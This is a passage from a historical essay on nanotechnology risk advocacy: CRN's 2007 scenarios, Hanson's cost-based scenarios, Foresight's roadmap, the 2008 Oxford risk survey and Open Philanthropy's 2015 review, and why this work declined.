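Bostrom was less sure that anyone could plan so far ahead. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), he recalled that farming had increased the population while people's diets got worse, at least at first. Gutenberg's printing press helped bring about the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and an improved version later printed *Mein Kampf*. Bostrom suggested asking how well today's methods of assessing technology would have worked before each of these changes. He thought the answer might make people more modest about their forecasts and draw their attention to the balance of power, the further inventions a technology would make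 possible, and the institutions that gather information and make decisions.

If Bostrom was right, a regulator that could learn and change course would be more useful than a detailed scheme like Phoenix and Treder's lock for nanofactories. But his essay was a short outline and did not describe such a regulator. CRN did not resolve these disagreements in joint recommendations, and its next large project was a set of stories.

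### How CRN wrote the scenarios

A scenario is a detailed, consistent story about how the future might go that planners use to test a strategy. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who became CRN's director of impacts analysis, ran a first workshop with a dozen experts from four countries, according to IEET's *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (January 2007). CRN eventually recruited more than fifty people from six continents. They worked for several months by conference call, online chat and shared documents, in what CRN called "virtual workshops".

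*Nanotechnology Tomorrows*, CRN's introduction to the scenario series, names thirty contributors, including Philippe Van Nedervelde, who had attended the 1999 workshop on Foresight's Guidelines. The writers' only rule was that nanofactories should arrive no later than 2022.

CRN called molecular manufacturing a "critical uncertainty", meaning it would affect nearly everything but nobody knew how it would come about. Fixing the date let the writers concentrate on who would build the first nanofactory and what sort of world it would arrive in. It also left out the question most scientists cared about, whether nanofactories would arrive at all. In ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*, Treder called the date "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous". He pointed to the National Research Council's call for experiments and to a request by DARPA, the American military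 research agency, for proposals on building things with microscope tips, though neither was a project to build a nanofactory.

Christine Peterson, in *Eight nanotechnology scenarios sketch possibilities*, predicted that many readers would find the dates too soon and told them to substitute their own. Changing the dates works for a general argument about arms races, but less well for stories full of particular elections, oil shortages and wars, which would have to change completely if nanofactories came fifty years later.

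CRN released the eight scenarios in December 2007, numbered in the order the group had finished them. Nanowerk, a nanotechnology news site, published them all.

| Scenario | Premise |
|---|---|
| 1. Secret Military Development | The United States and China each build nanofactories in secret |
| 2. Positive Expectations | Home 3D printers improve until nanofactories seem ordinary |
| 3. Negative Drivers | A pandemic wrecks the economy, and a public crash programme rebuilds it |
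| 4. Presidential Commission | An inquiry in 2019 explains a crisis over nanomanufacturing |
| 5. And Not a Drop to Drink | Singapore's deal to buy water from Malaysia is running out, and talks have stalled |
| 6. A Goal Postponed | Success with simpler methods draws interest away from nanofactories |
| 7. Newshound Notebook | Excerpts from a notebook covering 2013 to 2018 |
| 8. Breaking the Fever | Global warming proves much worse than the climate models predicted |

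The sixth broke the only rule, because nobody in it has a nanofactory by 2022.

### "Secret Military Development"

In the first scenario, published in Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007), anyone can buy a 3D printer for $1,500 by 2010. Early the next year, several hundred small printed drones, copied from a radio-controlled toy, attack an American base near Kandahar. Most of their explosives fail, and the army soon learns to shoot down the drones. In 2014, attackers use drones of the same design to spread a dangerous flu in four American cities, and a few thousand people die.

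Congress quickly passes the Fabrication And Bioterror Act, which puts monitoring software in 3D printers and strictly controls biology laboratories. Its wording is so vague that the operators of a non-profit workshop in Colorado end up before the Supreme Court for making computer chips using DNA. The Court overturns their terrorism convictions but upholds those under the Act. Dozens of similar workshops close or go underground. Meanwhile, the president starts a secret project to build a nanofactory, unaware that the Chinese military has had one since 2012.

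The American project succeeds in February 2017. It can now take a new military device from first design to use in six weeks, and its staff think they could do it in two. The president fears the reaction of a public that associates "molecular" and "fabrication" with terrorism, and decides to keep the factory secret until revealing it would bring some minimum strategic advantage. The decision is modelled on how the Allies limited their use of decoded German messages in the Second World War so that Germany would not realise its cipher was broken.

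In 2019 the US government hides millions of tiny surveillance devices across the country, many disguised as the radio tags on ordinary goods. The CIA sees no sign of the Chinese project, which succeeds early in 2020. That August China sends thousands of small drones to disarm North Korea in a "Six-Minute War", and most of the world eventually applauds. The following January, hobbyists in Texas wonder why the tags on their cereal boxes behave oddly and discover the American programme. The public wants to know why a government with a nanofactory let it suffer oil shortages when it could have made solar panels for pennies.

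The story is about whether to keep the technology secret. Drexler and CRN had both expected a short lead to be decisive. In the story, the United States leads by about three years but gains very little, because it cannot make full use of the factory without revealing it. Any secret weapon has this problem, which is a good reason to doubt that being first is enough.

The Six-Minute War is less believable. If China could disarm one nuclear state in six minutes, other nuclear states would wonder whether they were next, and CRN's own reasoning about arms races implies that some of them might attack first.

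### Trying the same policy in different futures

CRN said that a response that looks robust in one scenario may be dangerous in another. It encouraged readers to look for responses that would work in several scenarios, but left them to make the comparisons.

In CRN's scenario *Positive Expectations*, letting anyone own a fabricating machine works very well, though one disappointed futurist finds the result "a little boring". Hobbyists start with slow, clumsy plastic printers in 2008 and agree on common standards for parts in 2011. Two years later they are printing cheap solar cells. By the time nanofactories appear, people have had years of practice with similar machines and have tested safety rules for tiny medical devices. Worries about public safety limit the spread of unrestricted nanofactories, but households can build what they want from certified "nanoblocks", much as Phoenix and Treder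 had proposed in 2003.

In "Secret Military Development", the same freedom lets terrorists print drones. Restricting that freedom creates the opposite problem, and a narrower policy does not help much.

| Policy | Positive Expectations | Secret Military Development |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may own a fabricator | People learn to live with the machines before nanofactories arrive | Attackers print drones and kill thousands |
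| Tight controls on all fabricators and biology laboratories | Would stop the hobbyists who made the change so easy | No more drone attacks follow, but open research suffers and the secret projects carry on |
| Control only machines that place molecules | Works, because certified parts satisfy most people | Would not stop the drones, which come from ordinary 3D printers |

Inspections work better when governments are the ones being inspected. In "Secret Military Development", the CIA misses a Chinese project that is about to succeed. In "Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing", the Pentagon fears a Russian programme that the CIA judges, apparently correctly, to be mostly propaganda. Inspectors with real access would have found the Chinese project and calmed the fear of the Russian one. But that access is hard to get, since a country that thinks it is ahead has a strong reason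 to keep inspectors out.

A large government project can also turn out well or badly. In CRN's *Negative Drivers*, a disease called the Rot kills about a tenth of the people in China and the United States. The Gates Foundation offers $25 billion for research, and Congress adds $50 billion. The programme has a vaccine by 2014 and a nanofactory the size of a shipping container by 2016. The programme avoids the suspicion that ruins the secret American project in the first scenario, mainly because everyone knows about it and benefits from it.

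But the writers make things too easy for this programme. Nanofactories that can copy themselves appear in 2018, and hackers soon give older models the same ability. Phoenix and Treder had spent a whole paper trying to prevent this kind of breach, yet nobody in the story uses it to make weapons.

"Presidential Commission" is the most openly partisan of the stories. In it, a medical journal attributes 5,200 deaths to nanoparticles used against bird flu. Regulators respond with rules that also cover nanomanufacturing, and almost all federal support for innovative nanotechnology research stops for five years. The fictional commission calls it "simply wrong" to treat the two technologies alike, a point CRN also made in its introduction. The commission also blames politicians for ignoring small non-governmental organisations. The story explains CRN's position clearly, but CRN's own collaborators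 wrote it, so it is not independent support for that position.

### Hanson's cost-based scenarios

Robin Hanson, who had invented the betting market that Foresight used, wrote scenarios with no characters or dates. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, he started with a modest assumption about manufacturing, then added one more at each step and asked what would happen to costs and competition. He thanked Phoenix and Peterson, among others, for comments.

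| Added assumption | Main economic effect |
|---|---|
| Factories can put some atoms where they want | New products, such as smaller computers and sensors |
| General-purpose plants replace most specialised ones | More variety and faster changes in design |
| Small plants in or near homes do most manufacturing | Transport and factory labour almost disappear as costs |
| The plants are so cheap that they usually sit idle | Design and marketing become most of a product's cost |
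| A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | Whoever gets there first may gain a sudden advantage |

In the second step, he reasoned from the history of computers. General-purpose computers replaced most specialised signal processors, even though the specialised ones were faster and used less energy, because mass production made computers cheap and writing a program was easier than designing a new chip. A general-purpose factory would have to replace specialised manufacturing in the same way.

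If a specialised factory spends $1 million on tooling for a new chair and then $20 per chair, while a general factory spends $10,000 upfront and $40 per chair, the general factory is cheaper for any run below 49,500 chairs. It would take over the market for unusual furniture, while specialised factories would keep making the most popular chairs. CRN's writers mostly assumed that nanofactories, which are general factories, would take over every market.

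Cheap manufacturing would not make everything free if a few companies owned the designs. Hanson also thought that a company that owned the standards for home factories might dominate the economy, as Intel and Microsoft dominated personal computers. Other companies might sell "lifestyle packages", which would take most of a customer's income in return for the right to make a wide range of clothes, furniture, food and cars. Vassar similarly described a company that charges each customer as much as it can.

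His last step deals with the danger that worried CRN most. He thought the advantage from self-copying would depend on what goods cost just before it arrived, how fast the factories copied themselves, how far ahead the first group was, and whether that group had designs ready to build. If ordinary factories make a weapon for $1,000 and self-copying ones make it for $100, the first group with self-copying factories can afford ten times as many weapons. If general-purpose plants have already brought the price down to $120, it can afford only a fifth more. "Positive Expectations" ends peacefully for much the same reason, as years of better 3D printers have already met part of the demand that might have driven a race.

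Hanson left the technical dispute to others and thought his conservative scenarios were more likely than the radical ones. His method cannot predict a war or a panic, which CRN at least tried to imagine in its stories. But a reader who rejects one of his assumptions can keep the earlier steps, while one who doubts the Six-Minute War has to rewrite the rest of the story.

### The chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

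CRN's most prominent publication was *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008), a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2008. The book covered molecular manufacturing alongside nuclear terrorism, engineered disease and AI. Phoenix and Treder said that most existing nanotechnology posed no global catastrophic risk of its own.

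Phoenix and Treder thought molecular manufacturing could cause a catastrophe by speeding up other dangerous technologies, giving people new weapons, or starting a process that kept itself going, such as runaway replicators. They discussed war at the greatest length. CRN had already argued that fast-changing weapons would weaken deterrence, and Phoenix and Treder added that many countries could join the race, whereas the Cold War had only two main rivals. They also thought a smuggler could hide a small "starter" nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum.

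War would also do less damage to the winner. Robots could do much of the fighting, and a country with nanofactories could quickly rebuild what it had destroyed, so conquering a neighbour might be more profitable than trading with it. Phoenix and Treder thought weapons that needed no soldiers nearby might bring the fighting to civilians, so they did not expect wars to become less bloody.

Like Drexler, they believed that a lead of "even a few months" could be decisive. They concluded that if everyone accepted this reasoning, a country that built a nanofactory would know it was the first, because any earlier winner would already have attacked it. It would then have a brief period of certainty in which to strike, and the result might be a global dictatorship. Mark Gubrud, whom they cited, expected a closer race with no clear leader.

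The argument holds only if the first country to develop the technology acts without mercy. In CRN's own "Secret Military Development", the United States develops it first and chooses to spy on its citizens, so China would have been wrong to conclude from its survival that it was ahead. Phoenix and Treder's chapter also contains a good objection to the idea of a lead measured in months. They expected most of the work in developing "smart" weapons to be software. If so, a country could double its factories every day and still wait years for weapons that worked.

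Their figures also left some doubt about how cheap the goods would be. They estimated that a nanofactory would use about 200 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, energy alone would cost $20 a kilogram, which is too much for an ordinary plastic chair but very little for a computer or an aircraft part. They compared this to the energy needed to refine aluminium, although smelters use only about 15 kilowatt-hours a kilogram. Nanofactories might lower the cost by building their own solar collectors. Until then, they would have been more suitable for making expensive products, including weapons, than for supplying cheap goods to the poor.

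### What remained after 2022

No one had built a nanofactory by the end of 2022. CRN's *A Goal Postponed* came closest of the eight scenarios to what happened. In it, American officials gradually redefine "molecular manufacturing" to mean things laboratories can already make, and each advance with DNA or silicon makes the original goal seem less interesting. A small group trying to build diamond atom by atom cannot raise a few million dollars, because its slow progress puts off funders and the lack of money slows the work further.

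The scenario describes well how a field can stall without anyone refuting it. Real funding was about as low. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) records Phoenix's estimate that the world was spending roughly $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, unless somebody had a secret project. Even this gloomy scenario was too optimistic about the chemistry, since its researchers build a small piece of diamond in 2018.

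Some of the other predictions look more accurate, mostly where they did not depend on nanofactories. Armies now use cheap drones in large numbers, though ordinary factories make them. A pandemic disrupted world trade in 2020, and drug companies had vaccines within a year using existing biotechnology. Readers of the scenarios in 2007 would have been right to prepare for drones and pandemics, but they could have reached the same conclusion without assuming anything about molecular manufacturing.

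The arguments about what would happen if somebody built a nanofactory do not depend on the date. In 2021 Ben Snodin of the Future of Humanity Institute still thought that mature nanotechnology could make highly destructive weapons and extremely powerful surveillance possible, but that the nanotechnology of the day posed no global catastrophic risk. Nobody can test such claims yet, but people can check their assumptions, such as how fast a factory could copy itself.

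Phoenix changed his mind about the best policy. CRN had favoured a single international programme, but in 2014 he told GiveWell that gradual, public work by hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government project. He said it would have no military side, would give society time to adjust, and would be unlikely to put any country far enough ahead to frighten the others. The first two scenarios differ mainly in the same three ways, although he did not mention the scenarios in the conversation. One difficulty with his new position is that public development would eventually give nanofactories to both attackers and defenders, and he thought they would help attackers much more.

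There is no evidence that any government used the scenarios to choose or test a policy. Phoenix had spoken to the National Research Council's committee, CRN's best official audience, six months before the Task Force existed. Soon after that committee finished its review, The New Atlantis reported that the federal government had spent no research money on nanomachines, so officials had no programme to which they could apply CRN's advice. In 2014 Phoenix was still suggesting that a private donor bring together experts to check his analysis of the risks.

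## How the nanotechnology risk programme faded

Mike Treder left as CRN's executive director about a year after the centre published the eight scenarios. He had run it for six years, according to the biography accompanying his *Opening Remarks* (2010). He then became the full-time managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which had already published some of his essays on nanotechnology. Hughes (2011), in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, explained that a promotion at Trinity College had left him with less time to run the institute, so he had persuaded Treder to take it on. Treder had held the post for three years by December 2011, so he moved around the end of 2008.

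CRN has no clear closing date. Treder still sat on its board of advisers in February 2010, and Chris Phoenix was still listed as its director of research in a 2015 review of the field. The same review found no figures for CRN's income or assets. But CRN had always been two people and their volunteers, so Treder's departure halved its leadership. Its Task Force had still not produced the joint recommendations it was formed to write.

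At IEET, which dealt with human enhancement, ethics and emerging technology in general, Treder spent much of his time recruiting and editing dozens of writers. He had not left to work on AI, but nanotechnology was now one subject among many for him. Foresight was also broadening its focus beyond nanotechnology.

### Foresight's new mission

In May 2005 the Foresight Institute renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute. Its president, Scott Mize, said in *Foresight Nanotech Institute Adopts New Mission* (Foresight Institute, 2005) that it had "largely succeeded" in educating policymakers, professionals and the public about nanotechnology's potential. Christine Peterson had given a much gloomier account sixteen months earlier, when she told a committee of California legislators that a new state report on nanotechnology left out the field's original goal, systems of molecular machines that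 build with atomic precision. The Foresight Institute (2004) blamed the omission on federal confusion that had spread to the state. By 2005 people had heard of nanotechnology, but most had learned to use the word for something other than such machines.

Mize organised the institute's work around six challenges: clean energy, clean water, health and long life, farming, information technology and space. He said that Foresight, which had concentrated on the long-term vision and its risks, would continue that work but pay more attention to near- and medium-term applications. He hoped this would attract a broader range of allies.

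The plan suited Foresight, which needed allies after the Smalley dispute. A company that sold water filters made with nanoscale materials could support the clean water challenge without taking a position on assemblers. But all six challenges were about benefits, and none concerned arms races, surveillance or accidents. Foresight still did some safety work, releasing the last version of its Guidelines in April 2006, but it had stopped presenting safety as one of its main purposes.

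Foresight's leadership kept changing. In June 2007, after what Peterson called a lengthy search, it appointed Pearl Chin, a management consultant who had worked on supply chains, as president (Foresight Institute, *Nanotechnology Think Tank Appoints Dr. Pearl Chin President*, 2007). Less than two years later it appointed J. Storrs Hall, the computer scientist who had proposed a session on machine ethics at the 2000 gathering.

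By the time the institute appointed Hall president in February 2009, it had gone back to its original name. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009) said its mission now covered "nanotechnology, AI, biotech, and similar life-changing developments." The mission statement again included avoiding these technologies' dangers, listed after promoting their benefits. Peterson, who stayed on as vice president, said Hall's expertise would let Foresight cover a wider variety of technologies. Hall had written about both nanotechnology and AI for years, so the broader mission suited him, but Foresight's purpose no longer depended on molecular manufacturing.

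### The 2007 roadmap

Foresight's largest technical project of these years was a plan for getting from existing laboratory methods to molecular manufacturing. Drexler had wanted such a roadmap in 2004, and work began in June 2005 with $250,000 from the Waitt Family Foundation and help from Battelle, a research organisation that helps run several American national laboratories. Ted Waitt, the foundation's founder, complained in *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2005) that nanotechnology's promise had "continued to be twenty years away for the past twenty years." He thought clear goals and milestones would change that.

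The project attracted people who had kept their distance from Drexler or been hostile to him. Its early supporters included the NanoBusiness Alliance, whose president had mocked his ideas as science fiction eighteen months earlier. Its steering committee included the chemists Paul Alivisatos, Charles Lieber and Fraser Stoddart. Three national laboratories hosted workshops, and both Richard Jones and Robert Freitas attended. Drexler was one of the three technical leaders.

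New vocabulary probably helped. The organisers wrote about "productive nanosystems", meaning molecular-scale systems that make other useful materials and devices. A ribosome fits that description, so a chemist could join in without accepting that anyone would ever build a nanofactory. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) defines atomically precise manufacturing in a similarly broad way, as using a controlled sequence of operations to build structures with atomic precision. Living cells and some laboratory microscopes were already doing this. *Productive Nanosystems* also keeps Drexler's larger goal, describing arrays of artificial productive nanosystems that would work together like a factory to make products of any size.

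They recommended work on two routes. The first uses a probe microscope to put atoms or molecules where the operator wants them. This would require stable tips that engineers could reproduce exactly, tools that pick up a building block in a known position and detect when they have released it, and positioning finer than 0.1 nanometres. The equipment would also have to be small enough to run many tips side by side, since one tip is far too slow. In 2007 it was possible to move an atom, but nobody had the reliable set of tools that a manufacturer would need.

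The other route uses self-assembly. A strand of DNA binds to a strand with the matching sequence, so a designer can build a framework out of DNA and give each site a different sequence. Engineered proteins would carry useful parts, such as a catalyst or an electronic component, and each would bind only at its own site. Researchers had recently made DNA frameworks of about a million atoms, with many such sites close together. The method can make huge numbers of copies at once, but DNA and protein are soft, and Drexler's later machines needed stiff parts.

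The paper recommended starting with products that were valuable in tiny amounts, such as sensors, catalysts, computer devices and drugs. A slow process matters less when a gram of the product is worth a great deal. Sales could help pay for better tools, which could then make cheaper and more complex things. This plan answered the National Research Council's request for small, useful demonstrations much better than a design for a complete factory did.

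One of their arguments for urgency has not held up well. They wrote that keeping up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, would require atomic precision "probably in the next 15 years or less." That period ended in 2022. Chipmakers have kept adding components mainly by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, the bulk method that Drexler contrasted with molecular technology in 1986.

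The roadmap's case for funding lists thirteen kinds of product, from cancer drugs to display screens, and sets two goals for the United States, clean energy and better medicine. It does not mention weapons or an arms race, although it predicts "far-reaching, disruptive change" and calls for the United States to lead the world. Technical roadmaps do not usually cover arms control, and this one followed the example of the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which was also a planning document. But Foresight had always defended its two roles by arguing that the people who promoted the technology would also warn about it, and in its most widely supported project it only promoted the technology.

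James Von Ehr of Zyvex invited suggestions for the roadmap's next version in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available*. The roadmap said that governments and philanthropists would have to pay for the long-term research because companies could seldom afford it. Eight years later, Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing in the United States.

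### The 2008 Oxford survey

People who studied global catastrophes still worried about nanotechnology. In July 2008, the month in which Phoenix and Treder's chapter appeared, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The subtitle of Reason's report from the conference, *The End of Humanity*, still listed nanotechnology beside nuclear weapons and AI. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The medians were as follows.

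| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
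| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate of the total risk of extinction was 19 per cent. Participants rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as equally likely to cause extinction, ahead of every other cause, and thought the weapons more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people. They also thought the weapons ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. CRN and Drexler had argued since 2004 that weapons were a greater danger than accidents, so their argument had reached this audience even if newspaper readers had missed it.

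Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. The survey was informal, and everyone who answered had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes. The organisers also left out blank answers, though some people may have left a row blank because they thought the chance was zero. This could matter a lot for a technology that many scientists considered impossible. If thirty people gave figures and ten sceptics gave none, counting those ten as zeros would lower the median to about the tenth-lowest of the thirty figures.

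The figures are also hard to reconcile. The median chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons was higher than the median for all wars, although war is the most obvious way for such weapons to kill everyone. Perhaps some participants were thinking of terrorists or of governments killing their own people, but it is just as likely that they guessed each risk separately. The survey is good evidence that this group still feared nanotechnology weapons in 2008, but it provides little evidence of how dangerous the weapons would be.

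Some participants wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology, AI and human cognitive enhancement. Others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would get these technologies first and understand the risks. Bill Joy and his critics had argued over the same choice eight years earlier.

### Open Philanthropy's 2015 review

Open Philanthropy, then still a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, specialised in neglected problems and was a natural source of new money for work on nanotechnology risk. It looked into the subject because books on global catastrophic risk listed it and almost nobody was funding work on it. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the review GiveWell published in June 2015, was deliberately brief. It relied mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, a researcher at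 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised Open Philanthropy.

Like CRN, the reviewers thought cheap, mass-produced weapons were the main danger. Designers could also build and test a part on the spot, so new weapons would take less time to develop. The reviewers guessed that the most worrying products would include new drones and cheap centrifuges for enriching uranium.

The centrifuges matter because they connect nanotechnology to the existing danger of nuclear weapons. Drexler and Joy had both contrasted nanotechnology with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large plants. But uranium is fairly common, and much of the difficulty lies in separating the isotope that a bomb needs. If a nanofactory could make good centrifuges, more countries, and perhaps some groups smaller than a country, could build nuclear weapons.

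The review also covered arms races, terrorism, and attacks to stop a rival from getting the technology. It gave grey goo much less weight, and Drexler and Phoenix still expected other dangers to come first.

The reviewers found no scientific consensus on feasibility, and none of their interviewees suggested that Smalley and Drexler's exchange had settled the matter. An earlier report by Britain's Royal Society had dismissed molecular manufacturing, but Open Philanthropy pointed out that the dismissal took up parts of two pages. The Royal Society had cited only the Smalley exchange, Phoenix and Drexler's joint paper, and the opinion of George Whitesides. The five interviewees generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft biological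 machines to hard ones.

Drexler and Phoenix thought a version of the technology powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade if researchers agreed on a route and had substantial funding. The other three expected it to take longer. Neither condition has been met, so the decade that has since passed does not show whether Drexler and Phoenix were right.

They also disagreed about why progress was slow. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about feasibility and how to proceed. Jones thought the science was hard, though he acknowledged that ambitious, uncertain projects had trouble getting grants. The 2007 roadmap gives Jones's view some support, since it united eminent scientists behind a set of research directions and no focused programme followed. But hardly anyone funded the recommended work, so the roadmap does not show how quickly agreement and money together would have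 produced results.

A donor could have acted on either explanation. The reviewers considered paying for meetings and studies to settle whether the technology was feasible, supporting policy research, funding the technology itself, or watching the field until it became more advanced. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. The annual amount, $15 million, was about 1 per cent of what the United States was spending each year on its nanotechnology programme.

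Open Philanthropy did not recommend any of the four options, each of which had a drawback. Feasibility studies might speed up a technology that the reviewers were not sure they wanted sooner. Policy research might be premature. The technology posed no significant risk yet, and earlier attempts to build a consensus had run into trouble.

Waiting is reasonable if there will be time to act later. The people interviewed thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised by dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed them in secret. But this requires someone to watch the field, and CRN, which had done some of that work, had no published budget by 2015. CRN had also argued that the last steps, from the first working tool to many factories, might take less time than governments need to agree on a treaty. The reviewers recognised this difficulty and listed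 how much warning there was likely to be among their open questions.

In 2022, Ben Snodin, the former Future of Humanity Institute researcher who had written about nanotechnology in 2021, estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive in the next couple of decades if nobody developed transformative AI first. He called this a wild guess. He thought the technology could make human extinction either more or less likely, and suggested that two or three people should be spending at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years. That would cost much less than any programme Foresight or CRN had asked for, and it seems proportionate to a small chance of a very large change.

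### The missing chemistry

By December 2026 nobody had built the molecular tool that a nanofactory would depend on. Experimenters can use the tip of a probe microscope to move, remove or swap single atoms on certain surfaces. In 2008, a team led from Osaka used mechanical force to exchange silicon and tin atoms one at a time. This is mechanosynthesis, because the tip causes the change by pushing on atoms in chosen places, but it rearranges only one layer of a carefully prepared surface. A nanofactory would need the long list of reliable reactions that Smalley asked Drexler for in 2003, and nobody has produced such a list.

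Drexler's plan had moved far from the diamond arm. In the GiveWell review he described something like a 3D printer made of biological molecules and working in liquid. Tiny motors controlled by light would move a print head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head would remove a protective chemical group from a chosen spot on the surface, and a building block drifting in the liquid would then attach there, so the head would not carry any material. Repeating this would build an object piece by piece.

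The design avoids much of Smalley's objection, since the machine never has to hold a reacting molecule. But its parts would be too soft to place small molecules accurately, because heat would shake the head by more than the size of the molecule. Drexler expected such printers to make better machines, which would eventually lead to stiff ones. Jones doubted this last step, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

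AI has made the beginning of this route much easier. AI programs can now accurately predict the folded shapes of many natural proteins, which biochemists could not do in 1986, and researchers use related methods to design new ones. The 2007 roadmap called for better design software and more rigid engineered proteins, and researchers now have both.

It is less clear that this should change estimates for molecular manufacturing. A program trained on known proteins can propose new ones, but no comparable collection of tested reactions exists for a diamond-building tool. Someone still has to make the tool and measure how often it fails. Snodin's estimate left out transformative AI, which implies that he thought it could change the odds considerably, and AI has become far better at scientific research since he wrote. A system that could plan and run thousands of experiments might shorten the work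 greatly. That would support Drexler's old expectation that AI would speed up the development of assemblers, but it would be a reason to watch AI at least as closely as chemistry.

### Why the work shrank

The technology never arrived, and donors and journalists lose interest in a danger that stays twenty years away. This is the simplest explanation for the programme's decline, but it does not fit the dates for CRN very well.

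| Forecast | Condition or purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Unbounding the Future*, 1991 | Primitive assemblers, in an imagined future | 2001–2011 |
| Phoenix, 2003 | Perhaps ten years, very probably within thirty | 2013–2033 |
| Peterson, 2003 | A large project begun at once | 2013–2018 |
| CRN's scenarios, 2007 | A deadline set for planning | 2022 |
| Drexler and Phoenix, for the 2015 review | Heavy funding and an agreed route | About 2025 |

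Treder left in 2008, when all but the first of these dates were still years away, so a failed forecast cannot explain his move. The lack of visible progress is a better explanation, because Foresight and CRN had no series of small successes to show that a nanofactory was getting closer. Protein designers and nanotube makers could report better results every year, which gave Foresight's supporters plenty to celebrate but brought them no nearer to that goal.

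Meanwhile, public funding had changed what "nanotechnology" meant. By 2011 the National Nanotechnology Initiative included 25 agencies and departments and had invested about $14 billion, according to OSTP (2011), the White House's science policy office. Most people who studied nanotechnology's risks followed that funding into research on nanoscale materials. Trust Magazine's *Managing Safely The Gigantic Future of Very Small Things* (2007) describes the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Pew Charitable Trusts supported. The project found more than 800 companies, laboratories and other organisations doing nanotechnology work in the United States, and published an analysis of federal regulation by J. Clarence Davies, who had helped plan the Environmental Protection Agency. Companies across the industry were already receiving a voluntary standard for handling risks from nanoscale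 materials.

Foresight's Guidelines had attracted one corporate supporter in seven years. Nanoscale materials were already on sale, their makers could face lawsuits, and existing agencies had the authority to regulate them. None of this was true of nanofactories. The shift to nanoscale materials explains better than the missing technology why Foresight and CRN lost their chance of an official role, and the dates fit, since the shift was under way by 2003. It cannot explain a loss of government funding, because neither organisation had depended on such funding.

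Drexler and Phoenix may have made matters worse for the programme in 2004, when they argued that manufacturing did not need free-moving replicators, the basis of the grey goo scenario that everyone remembered. An arms race with cheap weapons was a more plausible danger, but it sounded like a problem for defence ministries rather than a small nanotechnology charity. Foresight moved towards near-term applications within a year of the paper, though Mize gave other reasons for the change. In the Oxford survey, people who knew the subject still feared the weapons. Withdrawing the grey goo scenario probably reduced public attention to the programme but lost it little support among specialists.

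The lack of money is easier to document. At the end of 2007 a donor offered to match gifts to the Foresight Institute up to $40,000, and Foresight said in an appeal on its blog that it had raised only about a quarter of that amount. Open Philanthropy gives the following figures for 2013.

| Organisation | Revenue | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | $814,135 | $945,461 |
| Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | $2,194 | $14,028 |
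| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Not available | Not available |

The federal programme's 2015 budget was more than $1.5 billion, which meant it spent the equivalent of Foresight's annual revenue about every five hours. Foresight may have spent only part of that revenue on molecular manufacturing, as GiveWell could not tell how much of its activity concerned the subject. Its sister institute's revenue was less than a researcher's pay for one month.

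Poverty made these organisations fragile, but they had always been poor, so it does not alone explain why they declined when they did. CRN could not easily replace either of its two founders, whereas a university department can carry on after losing its head. Independent commentators were no more secure. Howard Lovy, the journalist who had written about the Smalley exchange, closed his nanotechnology blog in June 2009. In his farewell, NanoBot (2009), he was proud that the blog had represented people who thought government and business were taking nanotechnology in the wrong direction, and he planned to write about the car industry and criminal justice instead. Phoenix was among the readers who thanked him.

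The remaining explanation is that AI drew people away from nanotechnology, but the early departures do not support it. Lovy went back to other kinds of journalism, and Treder went to an institute with broad interests. Foresight added AI to its mission in 2009, but it added biotechnology at the same time. However, AI did attract some of the most influential people who had once taken nanotechnology seriously. Bostrom, a charter member of CRN's Task Force, was working on a book about superintelligence by the time he stepped down as IEET's chairman in 2011.

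AI therefore explains why nobody rebuilt the nanotechnology programme better than it explains why the programme shrank between 2005 and 2009. By 2015 a donor who worried about powerful future technologies could fund AI safety, which had research agendas from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no comparable technical agenda for reducing the risks of atomically precise manufacturing. CRN, which he had advised, had published a list of thirty studies a decade earlier, but most of them were about what the technology could do and how soon it might come. Drexler offered only one safeguard, designing nanofactories that could make a limited range of products and no weapons. Phoenix and Treder had proposed much the same thing in January 2003.

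## People, arguments and money in AI risk work, 2006 to 2026

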